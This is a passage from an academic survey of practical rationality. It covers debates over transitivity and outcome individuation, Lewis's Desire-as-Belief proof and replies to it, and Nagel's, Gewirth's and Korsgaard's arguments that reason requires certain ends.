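Dreier, who defended the Humean view of the instrumental principle, also tried to rescue moderate Humeanism. In *Rational preference* (1996), he aimed to defend decision theory as an account of practical rationality that Humeans could accept. He proposed asking Maurice about comparisons that Maurice could never face as choices.

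Maurice's split ranking places *H*<sub>R</sub> above *R* and *R* above *M*, so by transitivity he must prefer *H*<sub>R</sub> to *M*. He can never choose between these two, because staying at home is no longer *H*<sub>R</sub> if mountaineering is available. But he can imagine staying at home with no question of cowardice, and ask whether he would prefer that to mountaineering. If he would, his preferences are consistent, but if he would still rather go mountaineering, he has the cycle *M* ≻ *H*<sub>R</sub> ≻ *R* ≻ *M* despite splitting "home". Dreier also thought Maurice would be irrational if he had failed to notice that his preferences went in a circle, or had noticed and did not care about what he was turning down.

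The attraction of this test is that it leaves Maurice to decide what matters to him. Mamou argues that passing it is neither necessary nor sufficient for being rational, using two variations on the story:

- *Mauricette* makes the same choices as Maurice, but she loves skiing and has no worries about cowardice. She prefers home to Rome because going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She would rather ski than stay at home whatever the alternative, so she does not prefer *H*<sub>R</sub> to *M*. She fails the test, yet her preferences make sense.
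- *Alanis* is like Mauricette, except that she does prefer *H*<sub>R</sub> to *M*, because she so enjoys the relief of not being homesick in Rome. She passes the test, but this preference is not what makes sense of her cycle.

These cases show that one question does not suit everyone. For Mauricette, we should split the outcome of going to Rome. Her ranking is then *R*<sub>M</sub> ≻ *M* ≻ *H* ≻ *R*<sub>H</sub>, and we should ask whether she would choose Rome over home if going there would not make her homesick. Mamou anticipates this repair and objects that people would have to check every such imaginary comparison before they could call themselves rational. But a standard of coherence need not be a procedure that anyone carries out. Nobody checks all her beliefs against one another, but they can still be inconsistent.

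Filipović's stronger objection is that Herb can pass too. Herb may well say that he prefers *F*<sub>R</sub> to Volkswagen, and *F*<sub>R</sub> to *F*<sub>V</sub>. These answers would make his preferences formally consistent without making them look any less circular.

A Humean can answer part of this. If Herb cares only about a high return, his preference for *F*<sub>R</sub> over *F*<sub>V</sub> violates the constraint on means and ends, because Fiat shares will pay the same whatever he turned down to buy them. If he also cares about the pairings for their own sake, a Humean has to allow his preferences, which are then no more irrational than those of Hume's man who prefers the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Transitivity would still rule out the professor's preferences if he cares only about rank and pay. So Dreier's version of the requirement can rule out some preferences,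 but applying it requires knowing what the agent cares about.

It may be hard to find out which outcomes an agent treats as different. Baccelli and Mongin think asking the agent works well enough in simple cases like Sen's, where the guest can say whether he was being polite. It is less clear that a gambler could say whether getting nothing with regret and getting nothing without it are separate outcomes for her. She might not draw the distinction as a theorist does, or she might draw it but not rank the outcomes as he expects.

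### Mamou's division of labour

Mamou thinks Broome was asking decision theorists to do a job that isn't theirs. In Mamou's view, they always start from a description of the options and assume that it includes everything the agent cares about. This is standard practice. *Money-Pump Arguments*, for example, defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything that matters to the agent.

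Maurice therefore cannot use both descriptions. He is irrational if "home", "Rome" and "mountaineering" include everything he cares about, but not if the complete list has two kinds of staying at home. Which list is complete must be decided before decision theory can be applied, and Mamou proposes a separate theory of representation to decide it. He understands moderate Humeanism as concerning only preferences over outcomes already described, so he concludes that Broome's argument does not affect it.

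He illustrates the division with an experiment by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer a programme certain to save 200 to one with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the experimenters describe the same programmes by how many will die, most people prefer the gamble to the certain death of 400. To call this inconsistent, we have to assume that "200 will be saved" and "400 will die" describe the same outcome as far as these people are concerned.

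Mamou is right that the axioms cannot supply this assumption. But moving the problem to another theory does not solve it, and he admits that an argument against Humeanism might succeed at the earlier stage. Filipović points out that Herb cares a great deal about which shares he is turning down, so his complete description will include that fact and he will pass. If the theory of representation forbids such descriptions, it restricts what he may rationally care about, which is what Humeans object to.

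Money pumps cannot settle the matter either. Suppose Maurice has booked a mountaineering trip. A travel agent charges him $20 to switch to Rome and another $20 to cancel and stay at home, then offers him the mountains again. Staying at home would now be cowardly, so he pays a third $20 and ends up where he started, $60 poorer. Broome compared this to stealing a man's shirt and selling it back to him, because the last offer takes away what Maurice had just paid for, the option of staying at home without being cowardly. Filipović replies that the travel agent knows nothing Maurice doesn't, so if being money-pumped is ever a sign of irrationality, it should be one here. In *The Problem of Reindividuation and Money-Pump Arguments* (2023), Filipović concludes that someone who adopts Mamou's solution can no longer use money pumps effectively to justify the axioms.

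Broome's answer seems fair to Maurice, but Herb could give the same answer about his shares. We can't decide which of them has really lost something for nothing unless we already know which differences count.

### Giving up transitivity, or keeping it

Filipović prefers to describe outcomes coarsely, as things people can choose and exchange regardless of the alternatives, and to accept that preferences need not always be transitive. If Maurice finds all three holidays acceptable, he can take the first one that comes up, and his cycle will do him no harm. This approach avoids the problem of splitting but gives up a universal standard of consistency. It also requires saying when cycles are acceptable, and it is hard to see how to excuse Maurice's cycle but not Herb's without judging their reasons.

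Huemer attacks moderate Humeanism more directly in *Moral Motivation*. He argues that beliefs should be consistent because they aim at truth and inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true. Desires do not aim at truth, so he sees no reason why they should cohere. A Humean can reply that preferences have to guide choices. If the dean offered all three contracts at once, the professor would prefer another contract to whichever he took. Maurice would probably not have this problem. If all three holidays were available, he would go to Rome, because staying at home would be cowardly and he prefers Rome to mountaineering.

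This is a good reason to avoid real cycles, and it does not appeal to truth. But it distinguishes the professor from Maurice only because we accept that cowardice matters to Maurice and that only rank and pay matter to the professor. If Broome is right, even the modest demand for coherence relies on judgments about which differences are worth caring about.

Humeans can leave these judgments to the agent, as Dreier did. Most people in the disease experiment would presumably agree that the wording should make no difference, so their choices would conflict with their own attitudes. Someone who insisted that she cared about the wording for its own sake would escape criticism. If that seems wrong, we have to say, as Broome did, that reason forbids her preference. Rationalists would then have an example of a preference that is irrational by itself, but requiring people to be indifferent between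 two descriptions of a rescue does not require them to want the 600 people saved.

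## Whether a desire could be a belief about what is good

A rationalist might hope that people's beliefs about what is good could determine what they should desire. Suppose a rational person desired each thing exactly as much as she believed it to be good. Evidence that it would be good to save the 600 people would then settle how much she should want them saved. If she had the evidence and did not care, her indifference would be as faulty as a belief that ignores the evidence. David Lewis, an American philosopher who defended Hume's view of motivation, used decision theory to argue that rational desires cannot match beliefs in this way.

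In *Desire as Belief* (1988), Lewis starts with a case that seems to favour his opponents, because a belief seems to move you against your desires. A philosophy department has to hire either Neiss, your affable and fair-minded old friend, or Meane, who is quite the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that this would be good, all things considered. Lewis replies that some desires are warm and others cold. You look forward to having Neiss as a colleague, which is a warm desire. You also want to hire the best candidate, and this cold desire can move you even though you feel no enthusiasm about it.

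This reply leaves open where the cold desire came from. Perhaps any rational person who believes that hiring Meane would be good has to want it. Lewis turned this suggestion into an equation to test it.

### The equation and Jeffrey's theory

Let *A* be any proposition, such as "John comes to the party", and let *Å* (pronounced "A-halo") be the proposition that it would be good if *A* were true. According to the *Desire-as-Belief* thesis, every rational agent satisfies this equation for every *A*:

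*V*(*A*) = *P*(*Å*)

Here *V*(*A*) is how much she desires *A*, and *P*(*Å*) is her credence that *A* would be good. If she is 70% sure that it would be good for John to come, she desires it to degree 0.7. In this simple version, things are either good or not good, so desire runs from 0, when she is certain that *A* would not be good, to 1, when she is certain that it would.

Lewis tested the equation within the decision theory of the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey. In that theory, the desirability of a proposition is an average over the different ways it could come true, weighted by how likely each of them is if the proposition is true:

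*V*(*A*) = Σ *P*(*S*<sub>i</sub> | *A*) × *V*(*A* & *S*<sub>i</sub>)

Exactly one of the possibilities *S*<sub>i</sub> is true. Suppose John comes to parties only when he is in a good mood, and a party with him is worth 1 if he is in a good mood and 0 if he is not. If he comes (*A*), he is certainly in a good mood, so *V*(*A*) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. Jeffrey's *V* is often called *news value*, because it measures how much the agent would welcome the news that *A* is true.

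The theory also needs a rule for learning. When an agent learns *E* and nothing else, her new credence in any proposition is her old credence in it given *E*.

### Lewis's proof

In a sequel, *Desire as Belief II* (1996), Lewis gave a short proof that the equation fails. It uses an assumption that later writers call *Invariance*: learning that *A* is true does not change how desirable *A* is. This looks reasonable, because Jeffrey's formula already evaluates *A* by supposing that it is true. Writing *V*<sub>A</sub> for the agent's desires after she learns *A*, the proof starts like this:

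1. Before she learns *A*, the thesis requires *V*(*A*) = *P*(*Å*).
2. After she learns *A*, it requires *V*<sub>A</sub>(*A*) = *P*(*Å* | *A*).
3. By Invariance, *V*<sub>A</sub>(*A*) = *V*(*A*).
4. So *P*(*Å* | *A*) = *P*(*Å*).

Step 4 means that *A* and *Å* are independent, so learning that something is true never makes the agent more or less confident that it is good. In *Doing What Is Best*, Piller puts this as the claim that nothing can be evidence for its own goodness. An example adapted from his shows how implausible that is. If there is an even chance that John is in a good mood, there is an even chance that it would be good for him to come. But once he walks in, we know that he is in a good mood and that his coming is good.

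Even if an agent's credences in *A* and *Å* start out independent, ordinary learning can make them dependent. Suppose she gives equal credence to the four combinations of *A* and *Å*, and then learns that at least one of the two propositions is true.

| | At first | After learning "*A* or *Å*" |
|---|---|---|
| *A* and *Å* | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| *A* but not *Å* | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| *Å* but not *A* | 1/4 | 1/3 |
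| Neither | 1/4 | 0 |
| ***P*(*Å*)** | **1/2** | **2/3** |
| ***P*(*Å* given *A*)** | **1/2** | **1/2** |

At first both credences are 1/2, as step 4 requires. The news removes the last case and spreads its probability over the other three. *Å* is true in two of these, so its probability rises to 2/3. *A* is also true in two, but *Å* is true in only one of those, so the probability of *Å* given *A* is still 1/2. The thesis therefore requires the agent to desire *A* to degree 2/3. If she then learned *A*, it would require her to desire *A* to degree 1/2, but Invariance requires her desire to stay the same.

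The same thing happens with other numbers, as long as *A* and *Å* both have some probability and "*A* or *Å*" is not already certain. Lewis concluded that we have to give up either the thesis or the standard rule for learning, and he kept the rule. Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief* that the proof also works against a thesis on which desire is only roughly equal or proportional to belief, because the gap between the two credences can be large in either direction.

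Piller suspects that the argument is flawed because it would prove too much. It does not depend on what "good" means, so it would apply equally to an egoist who tries to desire things to the extent that she believes they are good for her, and to a follower of Lewis's own decision theory who tries to match her desires to her beliefs about which option has the highest expected utility. This shows at least that the problem is not limited to people who believe in objective values.

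### Expected goodness

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, argued that Lewis had chosen the wrong equation. On Broome's *Desire-as-Expectation* thesis, a rational person desires something as much as she expects things to be good if it is true:

*V*(*A*) = Σ *i* × *P*(*G*<sub>i</sub> | *A*)

*G*<sub>i</sub> is the proposition that the world is good to degree *i*. This equation differs from Lewis's in two ways. First, it allows degrees of goodness, so it can distinguish being certain that a phone works half the time from thinking there is an even chance that it works perfectly (Piller's example). Second, it uses credences given *A*. For John's party it gives 1, as Jeffrey's formula does.

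Broome thought that Humeans and their opponents should both accept this thesis, and that neither side needs Lewis's. Humeans think that how good a world is ultimately depends on people's desires, and their opponents deny this.

The thesis is easy to accept because it follows almost immediately from Jeffrey's theory. If we sort worlds by how much the agent values them, every world in *G*<sub>i</sub> has value *i*, and averaging over these groups gives Jeffrey's formula again. But then the thesis gives her no guidance about what to value. It connects her desires to evidence about the good only if something other than her desires determines which worlds belong in which group.

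The Australian philosopher Huw Price had made a similar proposal in 1989, that *V*(*A*) should equal *P*(*Å* | *A*). As Campbell (2017) reconstructs Lewis's reply in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, Lewis thought Price's equation amounted to *V*(*A*) = *P*(*G* | *A*), where *G* is the single proposition that something objectively good happens. Rational agents with the same beliefs would then have the same desires. Lewis called this "a form of anti-Humeanism, sure enough, but not the right form". He did not try to refute it, though it is a much bolder claim than the one he did refute.

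*A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis* (2015) treats this view and Broome's as the same thesis, and proves that it is compatible with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases. A defender of the thesis would have to give up one of those conditions.

Campbell thinks Lewis's thesis always meant an equation like Price's. He argues that if the thesis is true, *P*(*Å*) must equal the probability that something good obtains given *A*. Because that probability is already conditional on *A*, learning *A* cannot change it, and independence holds automatically. This avoids the contradiction, but only because *Å* is no longer an ordinary proposition. In the table, *Å* is true in some cases and false in others, and its probability rises to 2/3 by simple arithmetic. If "*P*(*Å*)" stands for a conditional credence, Campbell has replaced Lewis's thesis with one very close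 to Broome's.

### Letting "good" change its reference

In Lewis's version, each *A* has one *Å*, which is the same for every agent and doesn't change when an agent learns something. Hájek and Pettit keep the original equation but let *Å* depend on the agent's state of mind, as the reference of "here" depends on where the speaker is. After learning "*A* or *Å*", the agent should desire *A* as much as she believes whatever proposition "*A* is good" *now* expresses, which may not be the proposition whose probability rose to 2/3.

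Lewis foresaw this move and thought it too easy. For almost any degree of desire, some proposition has the same probability. If I desire a holiday to degree 1/2, my desire matches my credence that a fair coin will land heads, but that credence is hardly a belief about what is good. Hájek and Pettit accept that their equation needs a substantive account of what *Å* is, and they argue that several well-known theories of ethics provide one. On the view the British philosopher G. E. Moore called subjectivism, "it is good that *A*" means that the speaker approves of *A*, so its content differs from one speaker to another.

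A familiar objection to subjectivism is that, if it were true, people could not disagree about what is good. If I report my approval and you report your disapproval, we may both be right. Hájek and Pettit answer that if we assume our minds work alike, a difference in our attitudes suggests that one of us has gone wrong, so we still have something to discuss. This explains why people argue, but a Humean would probably reject that assumption in the cases that matter most.

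Subjectivism cannot give the rationalist what she wanted, because evidence about what is good would be evidence about what the agent already approves of. Hájek and Pettit's other example is more promising. Many consequentialists hold that the right act is the one that maximises expected goodness by the agent's own credences. The content of "right" then changes when her credences change, which is enough to block Lewis's proof, even if goodness itself is the same for everyone. On this view, evidence could still show an agent what to want, if goodness exists.

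### Separating facts from values

The proof also depends on what an agent can learn. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, describe each possible world as a complete set of ordinary facts paired with a complete set of facts about value. They suppose that the agent treats the two as independent, so her credence in a world is her credence in its ordinary facts multiplied by her credence in its values. Learning an ordinary fact then never changes her beliefs about value. If *A* is purely factual and *Å* purely evaluative, the thesis and Invariance both hold, whatever further facts she learns.

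John's party does not fit this model, since whether it would be good for him to come depends on his mood, which is an ordinary fact. Bradley and List therefore think the least objectionable version of the thesis applies only to complete factual descriptions, such as one covering John's mood and everything else about the evening. For less specific propositions, the desire that something be true may not match the belief that it would be good.

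The agent in the table learned "*A* or *Å*", which mixes fact and value, and the model does not cover this kind of learning. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, also doubts that every proposition is something a person could rationally learn on its own. But you could learn something like this if a trusted colleague told you that either the department has already appointed Meane or it would be good if it did.

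A larger problem is that the agent in this model cannot learn anything about what is good from factual evidence, however much of it she has. This resembles the gap between "is" and "ought", except that it concerns evidence rather than logic. She could learn from such evidence that a policy will save 600 people, but not that saving them is good, so her beliefs about value would need some other source.

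Bradley and List think we should give up Invariance where facts and values are not independent. Suppose athletes in a decathlon are unsure how much each event counts towards being a good athlete. If they are poor sprinters and good high-jumpers, they will hope that the high jump counts for more than the 100 metres. If they learn that they will unexpectedly do well in the 100 metres, they may start to hope that it counts for more instead. So learning a fact can reasonably change how people evaluate the possibilities.

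### Whether learning something changes its value

Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, argue that Invariance contradicts the very theory Lewis used. Their proof concerns the proposition "*A* or not *A*", which is true in every case. By Jeffrey's formula, its desirability is

*P*(*A*) × *V*(*A*) + *P*(not *A*) × *V*(not *A*)

Jeffrey set the desirability of a tautology at 0, because "*A* or not *A*" is never news. Let *A* be the proposition that a certain woman will survive the day, and suppose that surviving is 20 units better for her than dying. If her chance of survival is 1/2, then *V*(*A*) = 10 and *V*(not *A*) = −10, which average to 0. If the chance is 0.99, then *V*(*A*) = 0.2 and *V*(not *A*) = −19.8, so news that she will live is only slightly good, while news that she will die is very bad. Once she is certain to survive, *V*(*A*) = 0. Learning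 *A* has reduced its desirability from 10 to 0, contrary to Invariance. Bradley and Stefánsson compare this with Socrates' remark in Plato's *Symposium* that people desire only what they do not already have.

Lewis defended Invariance by considering worlds described so completely that the descriptions include what is good in them. If a world's description settles its value, learning that the world is actual cannot change that value. For example, he asked how good it would be if pain were the only good and everyone were about to suffer excruciating pain for ever. He had to say that this would be good, though he did not believe that pain is good. Bradley and Stefánsson object that such a description would also have to settle how good the whole world is, and so would have to include an evaluation of itself. Someone can believe that rain tomorrow would be good without accepting any proposition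 of that kind.

Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, thinks the dispute about Invariance is only about where to put the zero. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, worth +1 and −1, and an agent learns that she is in the worse one. We can keep valuing that world at −1, which preserves Invariance, or we can move the zero to what she now expects, which makes that world worth 0. Jeffrey himself accepted a thesis that implies Invariance, as Stefánsson acknowledges in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* (2014).

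Schwarz seems to be right about desirability in general, but Lewis's simple thesis equates desires with credences, and the zero of a credence is fixed. If *V*(*A*) always moved to the same neutral value when an agent learned *A*, then on the simple thesis she would have to become less confident that a friend's rescue was good as soon as she heard that it had happened. Rejecting Invariance in this way therefore saves the simple thesis from Lewis's proof but gives it a very odd consequence.

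### Ann and Bob overboard

The simple thesis has a worse problem, which does not depend on Invariance. In an example from Bradley and Stefánsson, two of your friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard and may drown. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and just as certain about Bob. You also desire the rescue of both about twice as much as the rescue of one. On the simple thesis, your credence that saving both would be good must then be about twice your credence that saving Ann would be good. Your credence about Ann is close to 1, so your credence about both would have to be close to 2, which is impossible because no credence can exceed 1.

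The thesis sets the zero of utility at what is certainly not good, so "twice as much" is not meaningless, as it would be if the zero were arbitrary. If losing both friends is at zero, "twice as much" means that you are indifferent between Ann's certain rescue and an even chance of saving both friends or neither.

To keep the equation, you would have to be no more than about 50% sure that saving Ann would be good. If six friends fell overboard, you could be no more than about 17% sure that saving any particular one of them would be good. Alternatively, you could be 90% sure that saving Ann would be good and 95% sure about saving both, but then saving both could be only slightly more desirable than saving her alone. It is hard to believe that reason requires either attitude.

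The simple thesis fails here because it uses one number for two different things, how good something is and how sure the agent is that it is good. We can separate them. Let *Å*<sub>i</sub> be the proposition that *A* is good to degree *i*. On the generalised thesis,

*V*(*A*) = Σ *i* × *P*(*Å*<sub>i</sub>)

You can now be almost certain that saving Ann would be good to degree 5 and that saving both would be good to degree 10, and your desires will be close to 5 and 10.

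Lewis also had a version of his proof against degrees of goodness. It again assumes Invariance, but here Bradley and Stefánsson have a better answer. With Jeffrey's zero, "good to degree 5" means roughly "5 better than I now expect". When you learn that Ann is safe, your expectations rise, so her rescue is no longer 5 better than you expect. The phrase refers to different worlds before and after you learn this, as Hájek and Pettit proposed, but the order of the worlds from worst to best stays the same. Objectivists can accept this because they care about the order, not where the zero is. Bradley and Stefánsson show that if goodness levels shift in this way, Broome's thesis follows from Jeffrey's theory without implying Invariance, and the generalised version of Lewis's thesis is compatible with both.

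### Causes instead of news

Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggested abandoning Jeffrey's theory altogether. News value can be a poor guide to action. John's arrival is good news about the party, but dragging him there would not improve his mood. In *causal decision theory*, we weight each outcome by how likely it *would be* if we made *A* true, not by how likely it is given the news that *A* is true.

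In this theory, the simple equation works for John's party. If there is an even chance that he is in a good mood, the value of making him come is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2, which is also your credence that his coming would be good. If you then learn that he has come, you know he is in a good mood, and both numbers rise to 1, so the thesis still holds but Invariance fails.

Williams argues that this only postpones the problem. If an agent is certain how outcomes depend on what she does, the probability of an outcome if she made *A* true is the same as its probability given *A*, so causal decision theory agrees with Jeffrey's. Lewis's proof then works as before, because she must treat *A* and *Å* as independent but stops doing so when she learns "*A* or *Å*". Williams gives a similar argument for a version of causal decision theory that uses objective chances.

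One version survives, in which the weights come from statements about what would happen if *A* were true. Williams thinks its recommendations are terrible. Suppose the devil offers you a game in which a fair coin is flipped a huge number of times. You go to hell if it lands heads every time, and otherwise you get two sweets. If you refuse to play, you get one sweet. On some theories of conditionals, including Lewis's, it is true that if you flipped the coin that often, it would not land heads every time. Under this decision theory, hell then gets no weight and you should play. If we weight by chance instead, a tiny chance of something bad enough still outweighs a sweet.

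A defender could look for a better theory of conditionals, but Williams expects similar problems whenever the weights differ from the chances. Even if causal decision theory answered Lewis's proof, it would not rescue the simple thesis, because the example of Ann and Bob also applies there. Saving both friends is about twice as valuable as saving one, whether we measure an act's value as news or by its effects.

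### Why a Humean could accept the thesis

Lewis treated Desire-as-Belief as a rival to the Humean theory of motivation, on which action always requires a desire. Bradley and Stefánsson disagree. They read the thesis as a demand on rational agents, not as a claim that desires are beliefs or that everyone who has the belief also has the desire. As a description of ordinary people, the thesis could be refuted without mathematics, since people often want another cigarette while being sure that it would do them no good. Smith's version of the Humean theory already allows that reason may require certain desires to accompany certain beliefs. A Humean can therefore accept the equation and still hold that a rational person's desire moves her to act.

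McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, proposes that desires come from an emotional capacity to detect value, which works somewhat like perception. Differences in how people use this capacity could be another explanation for why some desires respond to evidence and others persist against it. On this account, a craving that survives good evidence against it need not be an irrational belief.

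A Humean can also take *Å* to mean that *A* would satisfy the agent's considered desires. The thesis then requires the agent to want things only as far as she believes they will satisfy those desires, which many subjectivists would happily accept.

Lewis also thought that if beliefs about goodness were tied to desires in this way, some of them would presumably be true, and these would be objective truths about ethics. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this does not follow, because every claim that something is good or not good might be false, as "the present king of France is bald" is false on Bertrand Russell's account. The simple equation would then have the strange result that a rational person who knew the truth about value would desire nothing, because they would give no credence to any claim that something is good.

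The nurse and the enemy from the example about decision theory can both satisfy Desire-as-Expectation. She ranks worlds in which the patient recovers as the best, and he ranks worlds in which the patient dies as the best. Each desires an operation exactly as much as they expect it to lead to what they consider good. If the enemy learns that he is mistaken about what is good, the thesis requires his desires to change. But the equation gives him no evidence that he is mistaken, so a rationalist needs an argument about goodness itself to show that he is.

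## Arguments that reason alone requires certain ends

Rationalists think the enemy who hopes the patient will die could be making a mistake, even though he is consistent and understands the medical facts. Nagel, Gewirth and Korsgaard each argued that anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to giving weight to other people, whether or not he cares about them. Parfit argued more directly that some preferences are irrational whatever else a person wants.

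Even if all these arguments worked, their conclusions would differ in strength. Reason might *require* an end, such as relieving other people's pain, or only *forbid* one, such as suffering for its own sake, or only *constrain* how people pursue the ends they have. A man who wants only rare stamps can obey a constraint against stealing without caring about anything else.

### Nagel on future desires and other people

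In *The Possibility of Altruism*, Nagel began with prudence. Suppose a woman will be in Rome in six weeks and will then have a reason to speak Italian. Nagel thought this gives her a reason to start learning it now, even if she has no present desire that the trip should go well. He then made a parallel argument about other people. One example can cover both, in which someone is standing on her foot:

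1. She believes that the present is one time among others, and that she is one person among others, all equally real.
2. She takes the pain in her foot as a reason to make it stop.
3. She can also think about the pain without using "now" or "I", as something that happens to a certain person at a certain time. If she really believes step 1, she must still see a reason to stop it.
4. A reason that she can see in this way does not depend on the pain's being present or on its being hers.
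5. So her own future pains and desires give her reasons now, and so do other people's.

Korsgaard (1993), in *The Reasons We Can Share*, explains the idea with the question "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" If a stranger torments me, I resent it as well as dislike it, which means I think my dislike gives him a reason to stop. But to him I am just some person. So I expect people to respond to my reasons simply because they are a person's reasons, and I have to respond to theirs on the same basis.

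Critics mostly attack step 4. A Humean can agree that in six weeks the woman will have a reason to speak Italian but deny that she has a reason to study it now. *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons* (MacIntosh, 2001) sets out what Nagel found absurd in this position. If reasons come only from present desires, a person may have no reason to prepare for something she knows she will want to do. She may even have a reason now to do something that she expects to have a reason to undo later.

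MacIntosh replies that fully rational people seldom face such conflicts, because they do not let their preferences change without reason. A person's present preferences normally give her a reason to keep them, since she is then more likely to get what she wants. She should change them only when doing so would better satisfy them. For example, a prisoner may want only a shorter sentence, while others will help him get it only if he comes to care about keeping agreements. His present preference then gives him a reason to acquire a new one. MacIntosh thinks a duty to be more prudent than this would disrespect the reasons people have now.

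This reply covers changes that people make for a reason, but many of the changes that matter to prudence just happen to them. A young smoker who does not care about his lungs may care a great deal once he is ill. If quitting would serve none of his present desires, MacIntosh's theory gives him no reason to quit, which is hard to accept.

Nagel's principle is less convincing when a person's values change. Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who plans to give his future estates to the peasants but knows that his ideals may fade. It is not obvious that he should give weight now to the wishes of the conservative landowner he may become. Adrian Piper's related objection in *Nagel's Internalism* is that someone can remain the same person while changing her mind about important matters, so her later interests need not be her interests now. If they are, a present desire to secure them could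 explain why they move her, which a Humean can accept.

The argument about other people faces a similar objection. An egoist can think about someone's pain impersonally and conclude only that the person in pain has a reason to stop it. She believes that each person, herself included, has a reason to end their own pain, so she does not treat herself as more real than anyone else. Nagel answered that a judgment about reasons should be able to move people to act, and that the egoist's judgment moves her only after she adds "and that person is me". He thought this made her a solipsist in practice.

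But she can add this without believing that only she is real. Piper observes in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that someone might have a strong sense of other people's reality, and even feel sympathy for them, without accepting Nagel's universal conclusion. Nagel weakened his position after Nicholas Sturgeon published a detailed critique in 1974, and by *The View from Nowhere* (1986) he thought that some reasons belong only to particular people. In an example that Korsgaard discusses, a man who wants to climb Kilimanjaro may have a good reason to climb it, though nobody else has a reason to help him.

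Thomas (2026), in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*, tries to revive the argument while avoiding Sturgeon's objections. He imagines an impersonal being who controls everyone's actions and knows every fact, including what it is like to be each person. This being has no reason to make person A favour A's interests over B's. Thomas argues that if the being then jumped into A's mind, it would gain no new information. It would seem to learn that it is A, but it already knew that A feels like A and B feels like B. If so, the thought "this happiness is mine" cannot give A a reason that the being lacked before the jump.

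The argument's weak point is its claim that the being learns nothing. David Lewis described two gods who know every fact about their world, including that one lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest. It may still be that neither knows which god he is. If one finds out, he seems to learn something, though not a further fact about the world. Similarly, a reason might depend on a person's relation to some happiness rather than on any information about it.

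If Nagel's original argument worked, reason would require an end, because the enemy would have a reason to want the patient to recover. Thomas's argument would establish less, since the being is impartial only because it has no reason to favour anyone. Thomas distinguishes this from having a reason to promote everyone's interests. A person who cared about nobody, including himself, would not violate Thomas's constraint.

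Nagel's parallel is still a challenge for people who accept prudence but reject altruism. As Wallace and Kiesewetter put it, if it doesn't matter to practical reason *when* a desire occurs, it is unclear why it should matter *whose* it is. An egoist who thinks she must plan for her old age has to explain this difference, but a Humean doesn't if he thinks that neither future desires nor other people's desires give reasons by themselves.

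### Gewirth on what an agent must claim

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive a moral principle from the fact that people act at all. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he argued that any agent has to accept the following from his own point of view:

1. He acts for a purpose, and so regards that purpose as good.
2. He cannot achieve his purposes without freedom and well-being, which includes life and health. So he must regard his own freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
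3. So he must hold that he has a right to them, which implies that other people ought at least not to interfere with them.
4. His ground for claiming this right is simply that he is an agent with purposes.
5. So he must accept that every other agent has the same right.

The argument starts from the agent's own judgment that his purpose is good, not from purely descriptive premises, so the barrier theorems do not rule it out.

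Someone might resist step 4 by claiming the right on narrower grounds, such as being unusually clever. Gewirth answered that he would then have to admit that he would have no such right if he were stupid. But even then he would still be an agent who needs freedom and well-being, so by step 3 he would have to claim the right anyway. This is a good answer if step 3 is sound.

Most critics reject step 3. Gewirth defended it by arguing that an agent who denied having the right would contradict himself by saying both that he must have freedom and well-being and that others may take them away. But these two claims can both be true. A boxer must stay on his feet to win and does everything he can to stay there, yet he does not think his opponent ought to stop hitting him. Williams made a similar objection in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). An agent will want others to leave him alone,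 and will resist if they do not, but he need not think they are violating his rights.

Gewirth could reply that at this stage the agent is making only a prudential claim, based on his own needs. That creates a problem at step 5. If one boxer's need to stay upright gives *him* a reason to do so, consistency requires him to admit that the other boxer has a similar reason, but it does not give him a reason to help the other boxer. To get a moral conclusion at step 5, Gewirth needs a right at step 3 that already gives other people reasons, and the agent's needs do not establish that he has such a right.

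The British philosopher Deryck Beyleveld defended Gewirth at length in *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality* (1991). He stressed that freedom and well-being differ from a boxer's victory because an agent needs them whatever his purposes are, so he cannot treat them as optional. This shows that every agent has a strong reason to protect his own freedom and well-being, but not that anyone else has a reason to protect them.

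Gewirth's principle would mainly constrain how people pursue their ends. It would allow the enemy to keep hoping that the patient dies, but not to kill him or lock the surgeon out of the hospital. Gewirth also thought that people must help others in serious need when they can do so without a comparable loss to themselves. That duty could require the enemy to help the patient, but not to want him to live.

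### Korsgaard on valuing humanity

Korsgaard's argument would require more than this. She had argued that a person who wills an end commits herself to taking the means, and in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) she tried to show that acting also commits people to a particular end:

1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. They cannot act on reflection without answering this question.
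2. They answer it by relying on some conception of themselves that they value, such as being a doctor or somebody's mother. Korsgaard calls this a *practical identity*.
3. A person can give up any particular identity of this kind, but she must have some, or she will have no reason to do anything.
4. She needs practical identities because she is human, meaning a reflective creature who needs reasons in order to act. So if she treats any of them as a source of reasons, she must value her own humanity.
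5. Reasons are by nature shareable. So she must value humanity in other people too.

At step 2, a realist would say that a doctor's reasons come from her patients' illnesses, not from the value she places on being a doctor. But even someone who accepts Korsgaard's account of practical identity can question step 4. We can need something without valuing whatever makes us need it. A person with diabetes values insulin, but she need not value her diabetes. Korsgaard would say that humanity is different because it is the source of all other values. But a source of value need not be valuable itself. If wanting a stamp makes it worth having, it does not follow that wanting stamps is worthwhile.

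The philosopher G. A. Cohen raised the case of a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. The first three steps of Korsgaard's argument seem to imply that this code gives him obligations, including some to do terrible things. Korsgaard accepted that he has obligations of a kind, but thought that if he reflected far enough, he would find that he must value humanity and give up being a Mafioso. Whether he would reach that conclusion depends on steps 4 and 5.

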